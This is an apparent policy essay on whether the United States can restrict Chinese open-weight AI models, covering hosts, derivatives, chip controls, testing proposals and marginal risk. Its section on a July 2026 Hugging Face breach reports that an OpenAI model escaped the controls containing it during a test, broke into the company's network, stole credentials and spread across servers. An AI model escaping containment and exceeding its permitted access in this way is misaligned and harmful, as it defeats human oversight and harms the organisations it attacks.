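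Blacklisting might not have restricted hosts much either. The Commerce Department's Entity List limits what Americans may export to a listed company, but a person who downloads a model is importing it. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, is already on the list, yet the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. Listing a developer could still frighten cautious companies into dropping a model they can legally use.

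### Existing copies and foreign repositories

If the US government ordered every American repository and host to delete Kimi K3, companies that had already downloaded it could still run it in a private data centre with no internet connection, where regulators would be unlikely to notice. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* gives this as one reason why a ban would be hard to enforce. Another is that the files are also on BitTorrent and independent mirrors. The order also would not bind ModelScope, a repository run by Alibaba. The government could tell internet providers to block such sites, as British courts did with pirate film sites, but a company that got past the block once could download the files and keep using them.

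Financial sanctions have a different weakness. Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A ban on such payments would therefore not have affected either company.

Kimi K3's licence makes the largest hosts more vulnerable to sanctions on its developer, Moonshot. A company that sells hosted inference and has revenue above $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Sanctions could stop an American company from signing, so it could not offer the model without breaching the licence. Hosts below the threshold need no agreement. GLM-5.3 was released under the MIT licence, which requires no such agreement, so sanctions on its developer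 would not have this effect.

### Renamed and reworked models

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, compares Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The report argues that models will be harder to remove because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

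Cursor did something like this with Composer 2, its flagship coding model, which it built by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code. The committees say that the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. A technical report from Cursor does name Kimi K2.5, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. So any concealment did not last, but customers could easily have used Composer 2 without knowing which model it was built on.

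The Senate's defence bill tries to deal with such models by covering any "derivative model" whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted one through fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). An investigator who has both sets of weights can often tell that one model is a light fine-tune of the other, because most of the weights will have barely changed. Distillation is harder to detect this way because the new model learns from the old one's answers and may have completely different weights. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, outsiders cannot examine its weights.

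Any rule on derivatives therefore relies heavily on suppliers being honest. The committees want suppliers to give buyers an "AI bill of materials" listing the models a product contains. A software company that wants government contracts would have good reason to fill it in truthfully, but someone who strips a model's safeguards and uploads it for attackers would not.

### The servers that large models need

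The largest models are too big for most people to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Just holding them in memory would take 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users would have to rent such hardware or pay for hosted inference, so governments could target the companies that provide these services, an option they lack with smaller models.

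The United States seems well placed to restrict hosts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than half of the cloud market, and American companies design nearly all the AI chips in data centres, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026). But at least 16 providers based outside China offered DeepSeek's latest model in November, and Chinese companies host such models too. If the government barred only American providers, customers could switch to foreign ones, facing only the inconvenience of opening an account and any loss of speed, reliability or privacy.

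American companies that sell hosted inference load the model themselves and can stop offering it to everyone at once, but those that rent out bare servers may not know what their customers run. Cloud companies' identity checks could catch an American firm trying to rent through a foreign subsidiary, though they would not show which model a customer is running. To enforce a ban on rented servers, the government would have to require much more intrusive monitoring of all customers, most of whom do nothing wrong.

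The US government's control over chip exports might help it restrict hosts abroad. Under the November rule, overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from training models on American chips. A data centre in Malaysia could still use such chips to run a Chinese model for a customer in Brazil. Washington could try to attach hosting conditions to future chip sales, but it would have to persuade buyers to accept American control over which models they run.

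### Why businesses would feel it more than attackers

A large company has lawyers, auditors and customers who ask about its suppliers, so it will often drop a model before the law requires it to. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but had made no decision. An attacker doesn't have these reasons to stop using a model, and needs only one willing host or a private copy to continue.

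Price adds to the imbalance. In July DeepSeek charged $0.87 for its V4-Pro model to write a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. A company that generates 10 billion tokens a month would pay DeepSeek $8,700 or Anthropic $500,000. An attacker who needs 10 million tokens would pay about $9 or $500, and might use a stolen account anyway. The company has far more money at stake, but it is also more likely to obey a restriction.

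DoorDash and Airbnb have used Chinese models for work unrelated to cyberattacks. DoorDash used 25 families of these models that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one, which it had built into a larger system, could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost at once. Airbnb's Chinese models handle about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.

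Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create enough uncertainty to make regulated companies give up Chinese models. He warned against scaring the big cloud companies into dropping them too, because "this will just drive startups to sketchier providers". OpenAI competes with these models, so Ball has a stake in the mild discouragement he supports, but his warning is sound. A reputable host can watch for signs of misuse and close accounts. If misusers move to a foreign host that does neither, hosted use in the United States falls, but attacks become harder to investigate.

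Restrictions on hosts make more sense if the aim is to reduce dependence on China, the House committees' main concern. A company that stops using Qwen for customer service depends less on China, even though nobody was misusing the model. Measuring dependence would not show whether there were fewer attacks.

### When DeepSeek's app left the stores

DeepSeek's phone app disappeared from app stores in Italy and South Korea in early 2025, after privacy regulators in both countries questioned how the company handled personal data. South Koreans who already had the app could keep using it, and the app returned to the stores after about ten weeks. The weights were unaffected, so companies in both countries could still download DeepSeek's models or use them through another host.

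Tom's Hardware says that a VPN is enough to get around a block on DeepSeek's website or app, but that unavailable apps and payment restrictions remain effective obstacles. It gives no usage figures for either claim, and a count of new installations would miss people who used the website or already had the app. The app removals also came just after a surge of worldwide interest in DeepSeek, so use would probably have fallen in the following weeks anyway. A synthetic control built from countries where the app was not removed could account for that decline, if it also covered website use. Without such a comparison, the removals are not good evidence that removing an app reduces use.

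### Testing first, then selective limits

The strongest argument for restrictions, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, proposes that the government test Chinese models soon after release, publish the results, and use them to decide which models to restrict and for which uses. It does not call for a general ban, and it accepts that nobody can recall downloaded weights and that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to allies.

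Part of the concern is for people who use the models lawfully. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CAISI found that Chinese models repeat the party's positions even when they run on American servers. It also found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

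Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly said it specifically tested a Chinese model before hosting it, and its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate such models themselves. Common standards would let those customers compare hosts. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that CAISI could run regular evaluations for $60 million a year. British and American officials have shown that they can publish a joint assessment quickly, as they did for Kimi K3.

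If a model failed, the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign communications technology to bar American companies from hosting it. In June 2024 it used those powers to ban the antivirus software of one company, Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it used them to restrict a whole category of Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars. The second approach would let officials restrict a model's use in power stations but not in a restaurant's chatbot.

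This is a reasonable way to protect a power station from insecure software. It works less well against hacking, because attackers will want to keep the models that fail the test on helping them. The article also calls for the government to "degrade" China's AI developers, which gives critics some reason to suspect that restrictions would serve commercial rivalry as well as safety.

### The letter against restrictions

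On 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Their letter did not mention China, but they asked the government to let American developers keep using open models that are "already available worldwide", subject to "proportionate safeguards". OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. American companies can inspect these models, adapt them and run them without sending data to China. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, says that using some of them helped cut its AI spending nearly in half. If only American companies lose access, their foreign competitors keep these advantages.

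Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommended. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. OpenAI also signed, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites New York Times reporting that it was privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open models but wants action against distillation by Chinese companies.

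*Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that the government should hold Chinese and American models to the same standard. The government would test all capable models for cyber risks, biological weapons risks and escape from human control, and keep those that fail off the market. China already requires companies to get approval before offering a model to the Chinese public. Anthropic also supports testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

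The two Just Security articles therefore agree about testing and disagree mainly about whether a model's Chinese origin should count against it. Neither proposes a remedy for private copies if a test finds a serious flaw after the weights are released.

### What an open model adds

Opponents of restrictions also question how much harm an open model adds. Its marginal risk is the harm people do with it beyond what they would have done with the alternatives. If attackers use a model in 100 break-ins but would have managed 90 of them with other tools, the model adds 10. A ban on American hosts would prevent fewer than 10, because some attackers would already have the weights or could use a foreign host.

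A model's marginal risk should be measured against what attackers can otherwise get, including other open models, resold accounts and closed models whose safeguards they know how to evade. Kimi K3's marginal risk in cybersecurity may be low, because it trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on benchmarks. But those models are a poor comparison if they refuse to help. CAISI's tests suggest that a weaker model that always complies could be more useful to a scammer than a stronger one that seldom does.

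The answer also depends on how many models are judged together. If five Chinese companies publish models of similar ability, removing any one model changes almost nothing, so each has a marginal risk close to zero, but removing all five could matter a great deal. The marginal-risk argument is strong against a ban on Kimi K3 alone and weaker against a rule covering every model above a certain level of ability. It can also become an excuse for never acting, since each new release makes the next one look like a small addition.

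GLM-5.3 was a larger step than most because it came close to a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. The House report adds evidence that attackers use Chinese models. Several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of one another in late September and early October. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. This was serious misuse, but it doesn't show whether the attacker would have failed with a different model.

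### Hugging Face's July breach

Restrictions can also take tools away from defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's network. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole login credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces.

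Staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with leading closed models. This required submitting the attacker's real commands and exploit code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, Zhipu's earlier open-weight model, on their own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

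The attacker was an OpenAI model that had got past the controls meant to contain it during a test. A ban on Chinese open models would not have prevented this attack, and could have slowed the response. The breach is good evidence that closed models' safeguards can obstruct legitimate work in an emergency, when there is little time to apply for special access.

This is only one incident, however, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Its staff needed a capable model they could run themselves, and a good enough American one might have worked. Closed-model companies could also approve security teams in advance. Hugging Face says the breach is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises defenders to choose a model and have it ready before an attack. If the government later barred hosts from offering that model, a company that had followed this advice could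 keep using its copy, while an unprepared small company would lose more.

### One company as gatekeeper

Hugging Face could restrict a Chinese model much faster than Congress could, by deleting it. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy the site, which would probably give it control over such decisions. Nvidia would have a reason to keep Chinese models available, because it sells more chips when more people run open models, and it already helps customers run several Chinese ones. But it has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open-weight model in October, so it would also have a reason to rank Reflection's models above Chinese ones.

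Jensen Huang led the opposition to restrictions while he was Nvidia's chief executive. He resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia also needs American officials' permission to export its most advanced chips. Those officials might be able to get a model removed by asking, without publishing a rule or defending it in court. Payment companies had similar power over Civitai and used it, though no law required them to.

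Concentrated hosting makes a distribution control more effective at first, since many users would have to look elsewhere at the same time. But if Nvidia removed a model by mistake or for commercial reasons, the model's developer and users would have no obvious way to appeal. They could move to another repository, and if enough of them did, Nvidia's next removal would be less effective.

### Controls before the weights are out

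A government has much more power over a model before anyone publishes its weights, and for Chinese models Beijing holds most of that power. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, so Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 should stay available. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

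The exemption fits China's wider policy. The House report says China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it restricted access, foreigners would keep the versions they had but might not get new ones. That could reduce misuse of future models more than any American limit on hosts, but Beijing would choose which models to hold back for its own reasons.

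The United States can also try to slow the development of new models. By late November, limits on rented chips and stronger defences against distillation were delaying flagship Chinese models, including GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Anthropic says its defences cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of reasoning that others can extract from its models. It has urged other companies to adopt similar measures because the copying would otherwise move to the least protected service.
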